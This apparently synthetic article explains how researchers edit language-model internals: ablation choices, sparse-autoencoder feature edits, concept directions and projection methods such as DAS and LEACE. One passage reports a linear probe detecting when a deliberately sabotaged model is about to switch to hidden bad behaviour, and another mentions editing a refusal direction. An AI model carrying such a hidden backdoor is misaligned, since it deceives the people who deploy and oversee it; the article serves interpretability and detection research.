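# Editing the Internal Representations of Language Models: Ablation, Subspace Projection and Their Limits as Control Methods

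## Representations and what it means to edit them

A large language model turns text into vectors, transforms them repeatedly, and uses the last of them to predict the next word. Representation surgery means changing the vectors partway through this process. Researchers do it to find out what a vector contributes to the model's behaviour, or to change that behaviour. For instance, they may want to make insults less likely, or to stop a person's gender from influencing the model's guess about their job. Some edits are crude, such as setting part of a vector to zero. Others follow a formula that provably removes one property while changing the vectors as little as possible. By contrast, prompting changes only the input, and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) adjusts the model's weights without anyone specifying what should change inside.

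### From tokens to vectors

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. In a model of moderate size the vector is a list of a few thousand numbers. At this stage "bank" has the same entry in the look-up table whether the text is about rivers or about loans. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

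$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling step, layer normalisation. Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, one for each token position. Both parts of the layer add their output to what was already there, so the vector at any depth equals the original look-up vector plus everything that the layers have added since. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one position after one layer is a representation, also called an activation or hidden state.

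The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads. Each head computes a weight $a_{t,t'}$ for how much position $t$ takes from position $t'$, then adds $\sum_{t'} a_{t,t'} W_O W_V h^{t'}$ to the vector at $t$, where $W_O$ and $W_V$ are the head's learned matrices. In "The queen lost her crown", a head might give "queen" a high weight at the position of "her" and so copy information about gender and number into the vector at "her".

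The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to one number at a time. Each output of $\sigma$ is the activation of one neuron. The activation is large when $h$ matches a particular row of $W_1$, and it sets how much of a particular column of $W_2$ is added to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

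An edit can overwrite a single neuron, replace the output of a head or an MLP before it is added to the residual stream, or change the residual stream itself between two layers, at one token position or at all of them. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) reduced toxic text from GPT-2 by editing only the last hidden representation, once for every token generated. An edit that late acts directly on the scores for the next token, while the effects of an edit in a middle layer first pass through all the remaining layers, where attention can carry them to later positions.

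### Concepts as directions

Editing a concept requires knowing where in the vector it is represented. The individual entries of the residual stream are a poor place to look. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using a thought experiment on word vectors. Multiplying all the vectors by an invertible matrix and undoing the multiplication in the weights that follow leaves the model's behavior exactly the same but changes what every entry means. Neurons differ because $\sigma$ acts on each of them separately, which distinguishes their axes from other directions.

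The usual alternative is to look for directions. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of early neural language models, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". The linear representation hypothesis extends this observation to concepts in general. It is the claim that a concept such as gender or refusal corresponds to a fixed direction $\phi$ in the representation space. If so, the inner product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in $h$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. Elhage and colleagues argue that we should expect linear representations because most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication and a later neuron can pick out a direction in a single step.

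*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis (all features that a network uses are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because researchers can attribute any failure to a badly chosen feature. Results also depend on the data. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75% on one analogy test and fell below 30% on a larger one. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, the relation between a country and its capital is approximately linear, but researchers found no such structure for companies and their chief executives, a pairing that occurs less often in the training text. Lee and colleagues conclude that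 the hypothesis is true or false only for a given model, layer, feature and dataset. They also point out that the mathematical arguments for linearity cover the final layer, whereas experiments mostly find the clearest directions and the most effective edits in the middle of the network, so the support for editing a middle layer, such as layer 15 of 28, is experimental.

"The direction of a concept" can also mean either the displacement that separates representations with the concept from those without it, or the set of weights that best reads the concept off a representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the two behave differently under a change of coordinates. Doubling the first entry of every representation and halving the matching weights downstream leaves the model's function unchanged, but it doubles the displacement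 in that entry and halves the reading weight. Because both are lists of $d$ numbers, a researcher can use one where the other belongs without causing an error in the code. The paper gives a milder example from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who studied how chat models refuse requests and used the same refusal vector for both addition and removal. Removing the vector depends only on its orientation, while adding it also depends on its length. Both edits work, but they support slightly different claims.

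### More concepts than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly represents far more than $d$ concepts. If so, some concepts have overlapping directions, and editing one can change others. The first evidence of this overlap came from neurons that fire for several different concepts, which researchers call polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a typical one, which fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

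Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation called superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. They trained a small network to pass five features through two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. The scheme works because rare features seldom occur together, so the overlap between their directions seldom causes confusion.

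The pentagon also shows how superposition affects an edit. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 registers as 0.31 along each neighbour's direction and as −0.81 along each of the two far ones. Deleting everything along the first feature's direction therefore weakens the other features too. A representation that contains only one of the far features loses about two thirds of its strength along its own direction, falling from 1 to 0.35, even though the edit targeted a different feature. This two-dimensional example exaggerates the damage. In a high-dimensional space, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, and each overlap can be small, but there are many more overlaps.

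Whether large models work this way is still an open question. Elhage and colleagues studied toy networks and warned that it was unclear what carries over to real ones. Barez and colleagues add that Lecomte and colleagues (2024) produced polysemantic neurons in networks with enough neurons for every feature, so such neurons alone do not establish superposition. Either way, the practical lesson for editing is that one neuron, and often one direction, serves several purposes. This is a large part of the motivation for sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

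### Reading a concept and using it

To test whether a representation contains a concept, researchers fit a probe, a small classifier that takes the representation $h$ as input and predicts a label. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the standard example of a part-of-speech probe, which should output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun from the vectors for "The cat meows for dinner". A linear probe computes $Wh + b$ and picks the label with the highest score. If it does well on examples it has not seen, the concept is linearly readable at the layer $h$ comes from.

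High accuracy can be misleading. A flexible probe may simply memorise which words go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) check for this by training the same probe on randomly assigned word labels and measuring how much worse it does, a method Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*. Linear probes tend to do much worse on the random labels, as they should, but nonlinear ones often do not. A probe can also pick up something that merely correlates with the concept, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Low accuracy can be misleading too. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a small transformer model of the board game Othello, taken from earlier work. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75%, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent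 reached 99%. The model did represent the board, but by whose pieces were whose relative to the current turn rather than by colour.

Even when a probe accurately reads a property from a model's representations, the model may not use that property. As Belinkov stresses, the probe is separate from the model, and its training does not use the model's own predictions. Suppose gender lies along one direction at layer 10, and every weight matrix above layer 10 sends that direction to zero. A probe would read gender perfectly, but changing it would not affect the output. This is an extreme case, but experiments have come close to it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when the experimenters had distributed it through the data as random noise unrelated to the model's task.

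For some purposes, it is enough to read a model's representations without editing them. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who used a linear probe to detect when a deliberately sabotaged model was about to switch to its hidden bad behaviour, with a detection score (area under the ROC curve) above 99%. This kind of detection doesn't require understanding the mechanism behind the behaviour. In that experiment, the representations that preceded the bad behaviour were so far from the others that many directions separated the two groups. Any of those directions could be used for detection, so the separation doesn't show which one to edit.

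Testing whether a model uses a concept requires an intervention, which means changing the concept in the representation, letting the model run on, and seeing whether its output changes. A change in the output is evidence that the model relied on the concept only if the edit altered nothing else, and the pentagon example shows how easily an edit can alter something else. If the output stays the same, the model may still have used the concept, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

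### Representation surgery

Singh and colleagues formally define representation surgery. Let $\mathbf{H}$ be the representation of a text drawn at random, so that $\mathbf{H}$ is a random vector. An intervention function is any function $f$ that turns such a random vector into another one, and representation surgery means applying $f$ to the representations of a neural language model. The definition uses random vectors because the goals of an edit usually concern properties of whole populations of texts, which no single vector can have. For example, the goal may be to make the average representation of toxic text equal the average for harmless text.

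Most edits in use replace a representation $h$ with $f(h) = Wh + b$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a fixed vector. If $W$ is the identity matrix, the edit adds $b$ to every representation. If $b = 0$ and $W = I - \phi\phi^\top$, where $\phi$ has length 1, the edit removes the component of $h$ along $\phi$. An edit can also be conditional, applying only to texts that show a concept.

Singh and colleagues name two uses of representation surgery, understanding a model and shaping its text. An edit made as an experiment can ruin the model's output and still be informative, as long as it isolates one cause, whereas an edit made for control has to keep the model working and remain effective on untested inputs. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm it by intervention and still fail to control the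 behaviour reliably, partly because other components can compensate for the change. Conversely, a vector that switches refusal on and off need not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete account of it.

Edits also differ in how long they last. An activation edit happens while the model runs. A few lines of code intercept the vector, apply $f$ and pass the result on. This needs no retraining, its strength is adjustable, and removing the code undoes it. A weight edit permanently changes the stored matrices, as in the work of Meng and colleagues (2022), who altered particular MLP layers to change single facts. Some edits can be made either way. Replacing $W_2$ in an MLP by $(I - \phi\phi^\top)W_2$, and $b_2$ likewise, has exactly the same effect as deleting the direction $\phi$ from that MLP's output on every run. The difference matters a good deal to anyone who publishes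 a model's weights, because users can leave out code that intercepts activations but receive a weight edit as part of the file.

An edit of any form should be complete, selective and small. A complete edit removes the target concept, or gives it its new value, everywhere the model could draw on it. A selective edit leaves other concepts as they were. A small edit moves the representations no further than the goal requires, under some stated measure of distance. A complete edit may fail to be selective. For example, Singh and colleagues mention the function that maps every representation to zero, which removes the target concept along with everything else. A small edit may also fail to be selective, because a short step along a direction that several concepts share disturbs all of them.

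This work began with word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker?*, found a gender direction in them and removed it from words that should be neutral, such as the names of occupations. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) objected that representations can still cluster by gender after a linear probe no longer detects it. Meanwhile, researchers began applying the method to the hidden states of running networks. According to Barez and colleagues, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) first showed that a trained probe can steer a model, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed concepts by repeatedly fitting probes and projecting out what they found, and Elazar and colleagues (2021) measured how such removals affected the model's predictions. Belrose and colleagues (2023) replaced the repeated rounds with a single formula for the smallest sufficient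 change, and Singh and colleagues extended the same mathematics to shifting representations toward another concept. By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters. More recently, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) steered representations along curved surfaces, for concepts that do not fit a single direction.

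## Ablating a component and choosing what replaces it

The simplest way to find out what a component of a model does is to disable it and see what changes. Researchers call this ablation and apply it to neurons, attention heads and whole layers. When a head is disabled, later layers still receive a vector in place of its output, and the researcher has to choose that vector. In one well-studied task, this choice changes the measured importance of a typical component ninefold.

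### Running the model with a part replaced

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". Prompts of this form make up the indirect object identification task, a standard test case. To ablate an attention head, a researcher first runs the model on the prompt and records its prediction. The researcher then runs the model on the same prompt again, but replaces the head's output with a chosen vector $a$. The remaining components run as usual, though their inputs may now differ. Finally, the researcher compares the two predictions.

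Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write $M(x)$ for the model's prediction on prompt $x$, $A(x)$ for the component's normal output, and $M_A(x,a)$ for the prediction when $a$ takes the place of $A(x)$. They measure the component's importance as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big),$$

where $D$ is the set of task prompts and $\mathcal{L}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Since the comparison is with the unedited model's prediction, right or wrong, an ablation that corrects a mistake also counts as a change. Other studies measure accuracy, or the gap between the logits of "John" and "Mary" (a logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities).

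Four replacements are in common use or serious contention:

$$a_{\text{zero}} = 0, \qquad a_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}[A(x')], \qquad a_{\text{resample}} = A(x') \text{ with } x'\sim D,$$

$$a_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big).$$

Resampling replaces the component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen prompt. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed, replaces it with the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

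Suppose a head adds 6 to the logit of the right answer on this prompt, 5 on average over the reference prompts, and 4 on the prompt the researcher draws for resampling. Suppose also that nothing later in the model reacts to the edit.

| Replacement | Head now adds | Measured effect | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | What happens if the head contributes nothing at all? |
| Mean | 5 | 1 | What does the head add here beyond its usual contribution? |
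| Resampled | 4 | 2 | What happens if the head responds as it would to another prompt? |
| Optimal | a constant found by training | depends on the loss | How well can the rest of the model do without information from the head? |

All of these numbers are correct. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the first two by splitting a head's output into its mean and its deviation from the mean, here 5 and 1. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. An engineer who wants to delete the head to save computation needs the zero-ablation result, 6. A researcher studying how the model distinguishes prompts needs the mean-ablation result, 1, because the other 5 is the same for every prompt.

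The effect of mean ablation therefore depends on which prompts are averaged. If the head adds 0.5 on average over ordinary web text, a researcher who uses that average will report an effect of 5.5. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts. Researchers use this to isolate a specific behavior. If every reference prompt is a grammatical sentence about two people and a gift, the ablation preserves information about general grammar and isolates the choice of name.

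Resampling from a single prompt gives a noisy estimate, so researchers average over many prompts. In this example the average effect would be 1, the same as for mean ablation, because the head's contribution simply adds to the logit. The two methods differ in real networks because those are nonlinear. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many different activations.

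### Lost information and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose the head adds between 4 and 6 on every prompt in the training data. Training shaped the later layers to work with values in that range but did not constrain what they do at 0. Zero ablation removes the information the head carried about the prompt, but it also gives the later layers a value they did not receive in training. The measured damage includes both effects.

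Li and Janson distinguish two effects of replacing a component's output, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt. Spoofing occurs when the replacement carries misleading information, either because it suggests a different prompt or because it is inconsistent with the other components in a way that no real prompt would produce. In their example, a classifier relies entirely on one component to choose between two labels. If the component's information were missing, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's output from an input with the other label, the classifier assigns probability one to the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Resampling can therefore cause severe spoofing even though the component does produce every inserted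 value on some input.

Zero is a more unnatural replacement value in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the units most responsive to a grammatical rule, once with zeros and once with means, and compared the drops in accuracy. The drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mean activations in these models are around $10^{-4}$ or less, so both methods insert nearly the same number. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose mean activations are often far from zero. The choice between zeros and means therefore matters particularly for the older literature, much of which studied GPT-2. Training also affects how unnatural zero is. A network trained with layer dropout, which skips random layers during training, has learned to work with missing outputs.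 Li and Janson warn against retraining a model this way just to study it, because the result is a different model that probably spreads the same work over more components.

The mean can also be unnatural. In GPT-2 small, the representations of the seven days of the week form a circle, and their average lies near the centre, which represents no day. *Causal scrubbing*, a proposal for testing explanations of what a network computes, raises the same general objection to using the mean and recommends resampling, which at least inserts a real activation. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) suggests setting a neuron to its most common value instead. Neither method fully solves the problem, because the replacement must also fit with the surrounding activations. Li and Janson note that a neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer,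 so nearly any replacement creates a combination that the model has never produced.

### The least damaging constant

Some spoofing is unavoidable, but optimal ablation minimises it. Among all replacements that carry no information about the current prompt, it gives the lowest $\Delta$. Zero and the mean are constants, so the optimal constant is by definition at least as good as either. Resampling inserts a random vector chosen without regard to the prompt, so its average $\Delta$ is an average over constants and cannot be lower than the $\Delta$ of the best constant.

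The optimal constant has no general formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same for every component it studies, with up to 1,000 training steps each. Training is unnecessary when everything after the component is linear and the loss is the squared error, because the best constant is then the mean.

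Li and Janson tested the methods on all 156 attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the task about Mary and John. The average $\Delta$ was 0.0584 with zeros, 0.0559 with resampling, 0.0405 with means and 0.0035 with optimal constants. For the median component, the damage measured by optimal ablation was 11.1% of that measured by zero ablation, 17.7% of that by resampling and 33.0% of that by mean ablation. The optimal constant carries no more information about the prompt than zero does, so lost information cannot explain the gap, and most of the damage the older methods measured here came from spoofing.

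The choice of ablation method also affects how much of a model appears necessary for a task. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that suffices for a task. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything else and checking whether the model can still do the task. When 1,000 connections were kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 62% lower loss than the best under mean ablation, and 88% lower than the best under resampling.

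Training the constant in optimal ablation can activate a mechanism that the unedited model does not use for the task, and a circuit may then look sufficient only because of that mechanism. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, since spare mechanisms for them would waste model capacity.

In an example from *Causal scrubbing*, a model normally relies on modules M1 and M2. Because it was trained with dropout, it switches to a third module, M3, when M2 outputs zero, and does almost as well. Zero ablation of M2 therefore has almost no effect, which makes M2 look irrelevant. Resampling M2 gives the model a wrong signal that it still relies on, so performance drops. *Causal scrubbing* takes the drop as evidence that M2 matters, but Li and Janson would count most of it as spoofing. The model uses M2 but could manage without it. Resampling is the better test of whether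 a model uses a component. A researcher who plans to delete M2 permanently should care more about whether the model needs it, which optimal ablation tests better.

Practical difficulty also affects the choice. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation to validate its circuits, although it describes full causal scrubbing as stricter. In early tests, even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to meet.

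### Where the choice changes the conclusion

In many experiments, the choice of replacement hardly matters. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts that teach a model to add two numbers and then add one more. Ablating the heads responsible returned the model to ordinary addition, with 0% accuracy on the add-one task and 100% on ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or the heads' output on a matching prompt for ordinary addition. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Replacing the heads' output with zeros lowered the score by 40.6, and replacing it with means lowered it by 36.3. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6.

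The results are less stable when the heads being studied have small individual effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searched GPT-2 small for backup heads, which take over when another head fails. Ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one alone gave a detection score of 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's own method, which ablates heads in combination, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across four kinds of replacement. For this task, which heads were ablated together mattered more than what replaced them.

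Circuit tests are the most sensitive to the choice of replacement, because they replace nearly the whole model at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits did slightly better on inputs from the same band as those used to extract them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when the replacements were resampled activations ($p \le 0.028$), but in none when they were mean activations. When they were zeros, the advantage disappeared, and in two models it reversed. The paper attributes the advantage to the resampled activations rather than to specialisation of the circuits.

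Zeroing everything outside a set of components can also make the set look more important than it is. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a comparison set of heads labelled "Near-zero" kept 69.9% of Llama-3B's accuracy when all the other heads output zero, yet removing the same set reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper suggests that other heads do the same thing as the set, or that zeroing them removed interference. Comparing the set with random components helps to interpret such results. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) reports that eight components at one position were enough to reproduce a prediction when all the others at that position output zero. Eight random components never did so in 115 attempts, so redundancy across the whole model cannot explain the result.

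### Editing one feature of a sparse autoencoder

Since heads and neurons usually serve several purposes, researchers also edit the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE first encodes a representation $h$ as a long list of feature activations, then decodes the list to approximate $h$. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the two steps are

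$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the representation. Training minimises the squared error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ plus a penalty on the feature activations, which keeps most of them at zero. The largest of these SAEs had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

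To edit a feature, a researcher encodes $h$, changes $f_i$ to a new value $f_i'$ and decodes. The model can continue from the decoded vector alone, which drops the reconstruction error $h-\hat h$, or the researcher can add the error back. With the error restored, the edit is just

$$h' = h + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i.$$

When the SAE's reconstruction error is kept, setting a feature with activation 3 to zero subtracts $3d_i$ from the representation and changes nothing else. Dropping the error is a much larger intervention. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the representations, so dropping the error could remove up to 35% before any feature is edited. In that case, a fair comparison uses the unedited reconstruction as its baseline, so that the loss from reconstruction doesn't count as an effect of the feature. However, keeping the error also keeps any part of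 the concept that the SAE failed to capture, which the edit doesn't change.

Zero is a more natural replacement value for an SAE feature than for an attention head, because the feature is already at zero on most text. Researchers can also clamp a feature, holding it at a fixed value whatever the input. In the best-known case, they raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge, according to an online summary of *Scaling Monosemanticity: Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*. The experiment shows how the feature can affect the model when pushed far outside its normal range, but it provides little evidence about the feature's role in ordinary text.

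A feature can also respond to more than one concept. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of the bridge feature were almost all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that if a feature indicates errors in code only at its highest activations and has other functions at lower ones, removing it entirely will also remove some of the model's abilities.

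### Suppressing a feature by degrees

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) measured how much the most active neurons or features overlap between concepts in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. For each concept in a dataset, they listed the 80 neurons in Gemma-2-2B with the highest average activation, then divided the number of neurons on every list by the number on at least one. For four parts of speech, this overlap was about 38%. It fell to about 18% in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,000 features and was lower still in one with 65,000. SAE features are more specific to individual concepts than neurons are, but many of the most active ones still respond to every concept tested.

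A shared feature can still be useful if it takes different values for different concepts. To measure this, Fereidouni and colleagues compared each neuron's activation distributions across concepts using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. For the 14 topic classes of the DBpedia dataset, the average distance was 0.405 in the base model, 0.621 in the smaller SAE and 0.680 in the larger. These scores may make SAEs look somewhat better than they are, since any feature that is active for only one concept automatically scores 1.

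Their editing method, attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP), makes use of these differences. It estimates how likely an activation $f$ is to come from the target concept $c$, treating all the concepts in the dataset as equally common beforehand, and shrinks the activation in proportion:

$$p(c\mid f) = \frac{p(f\mid c)}{\sum_m p(f\mid c_m)}, \qquad f' = \big(1 - p(c\mid f)\big)\,f.$$

APP leaves activations more than 2.5 standard deviations from the concept's mean unchanged, because the estimate is unreliable there. Suppose the target concept is sport, and an activation of 3 has a density of 0.3 in sports articles and densities that sum to 0.1 over the other topics. The posterior probability of sport is then 0.75, so APP reduces the activation by 75%, from 3 to 0.75. Full masking, the usual form of feature ablation, would set the activation to zero in every article.

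To score an edit, Fereidouni and colleagues subtract the average drop in accuracy on the other concepts from the drop on the target concept. They also record the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B on parts of speech and on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. The SAE is the version with 65,000 features, about 93 of which are active at a time. AURA is an earlier method that dampens each neuron by a fixed factor based on how well it detects the target concept.

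| Edited in | Method | Parts of speech: accuracy gap | Perplexity increase | AG News: accuracy gap | Perplexity increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Full masking | 0.115 | 22.87 | 0.096 | 16.91 |
| Base model | APP | 0.224 | 0.57 | 0.347 | 0.39 |
| SAE | Full masking | 0.000 | 1.71 | 0.602 | 4.76 |
| SAE | AURA | 0.406 | 0.36 | 0.577 | 0.59 |
| SAE | APP | 0.302 | 0.34 | 0.601 | 0.23 |

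On AG News, full masking in the SAE lowered the model's confidence almost equally for the target and the other topics, with a gap of 0.006, compared with 0.442 for APP. The two methods appear equally selective if one looks only at accuracy. Over the whole study, APP raised perplexity least in all 25 comparisons on Gemma, while AURA more often had the largest accuracy gap.

Using SAE features instead of neurons improved APP's results in 38 of 40 comparisons, but improved those of full masking in only 19. The SAE therefore helps mainly when the edit accounts for how strongly a feature is active. However, APP needs labelled examples of every concept it is meant to protect. Its formula leaves out any unlisted concept, so APP can suppress a feature that such a concept depends on, and the accuracy gap will not reflect the loss.

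## Finding a direction and projecting it out

Ablating a head or an SAE feature isolates a concept only if some head or feature happens to match it. Researchers can instead start from the concept, by collecting representations of texts with and without it, estimating a direction that separates the two groups, and deleting that direction from the representation. The deletion takes one line of algebra. Estimating the direction is harder, because reasonable methods give different directions and sometimes different numbers of directions.

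### Estimating a direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) compared several methods for finding a sentiment direction. Their prompts were templated film reviews, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", that ended just before the verdict. At each layer, they recorded the representation $h$ at the adjective and looked for a direction separating the positive prompts $P$ from the negative prompts $N$.

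The simplest estimate is the difference of class means,

$$r \;\propto\; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} h_x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} h_x .$$

Alternatively, a researcher can train a linear probe and take the direction from its weights. A logistic regression probe gives the probability of a positive review as $1/(1+e^{-w\cdot h})$, and the direction is $w/\|w\|$.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most. Tigges and colleagues ran it on all the representations together, without labels. This works when the concept is what varies most, as in a template where only the sentiment words change. For messier text, researchers use contrast pairs. *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) feeds BERT, an older model that predicts missing words, pairs of sentences that differ only in gender, then subtracts one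 representation in each pair from the other and runs PCA on the differences. The subtraction cancels much of what the two sentences share. Keeping several components gives a subspace instead of a single direction.

Means, probes and PCA all ignore what the model does with the representation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains the direction on the model's output. For a candidate unit vector $\theta$, it takes a positive prompt and replaces the component along $\theta$ with the value from a negative one:

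$$h' = h + \theta\,(\theta\cdot h_{\text{other}} - \theta\cdot h).$$

The model runs on from $h'$, and gradient descent adjusts $\theta$ so that the swap changes the verdict as much as possible.

The table compares the four methods. The first column of results, from GPT-2 small, shows how accurately each direction classifies the words with the most extreme values along it as positive or negative, as judged by GPT-4. The other two, from Pythia 1.4B, show the share of verdicts that flipped when Tigges and colleagues swapped the component along the direction, at the best layer for each method.

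| Method | Word sentiment read correctly | Verdicts flipped, template prompts | Verdicts flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Probe weights | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| PCA | 81% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| DAS | 86% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Random direction | not reported | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The probe detects sentiment best, but on real reviews its direction is no better than the difference of means at changing the verdict. DAS flips the verdict on three times as many real reviews as either, although it was fitted only to the template prompts. We would expect DAS to have some advantage, since its training rewards flipping verdicts. A large effect also doesn't establish that the model normally uses the direction DAS found.

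### Why the estimates differ

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference of means and the probe weights were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The directions found by DAS and a clustering method had a similarity of 0.73. No method had a similarity above 0.03 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all the estimates are noisy versions of one direction. But the methods can disagree even with unlimited data, so noise is only part of the explanation.

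*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) compares two formulas for a concept's direction. Let the rows of $X$ be representations with mean zero, and let $y$ hold their labels. The least-squares predictor of the label has weights $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$. The covariance between representation and label points along $X^\top y$, which is parallel to the difference of means when the concept has two values. The factor $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ in the predictor reduces the weight on coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons.

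Suppose that representations have two coordinates and that half the texts have the concept. The class means are $(1,1)$ for texts with the concept and $(-1,-1)$ for texts without it. Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second has variance 4. The difference of means, which shows how the concept shifts the average representation, points along $(1,1)$, at 45 degrees to the first axis. The regression weights, which best predict the concept from a representation, point along $(4,1)$, at 14 degrees, because the first coordinate varies less within each class. PCA finds the direction in which the representations vary most, which is at 73 degrees, close to the noisier second axis.

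The choice of direction affects how much of the concept deletion removes. The class means start 2.83 apart. Deleting the probe's direction, $(4,1)$, leaves them 1.46 apart, so a new probe can still recover the concept. Deleting the difference of means makes the two means equal, and Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* (2023) that no linear probe can then do better than a constant guess.

### Choosing the layer and the token

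A direction estimated at one layer may mean little at another, so researchers usually repeat the estimate at every layer and keep the one that scores best on held-out examples. Which layer they choose depends on the measure they use. In *LEACE*, erasing part of speech from BERT one layer at a time damaged word prediction most at layer 11. Earlier work had found that probes predicted part of speech best from earlier layers, so a researcher who chose by probe accuracy would have missed the layer where erasure had the largest effect on word prediction.

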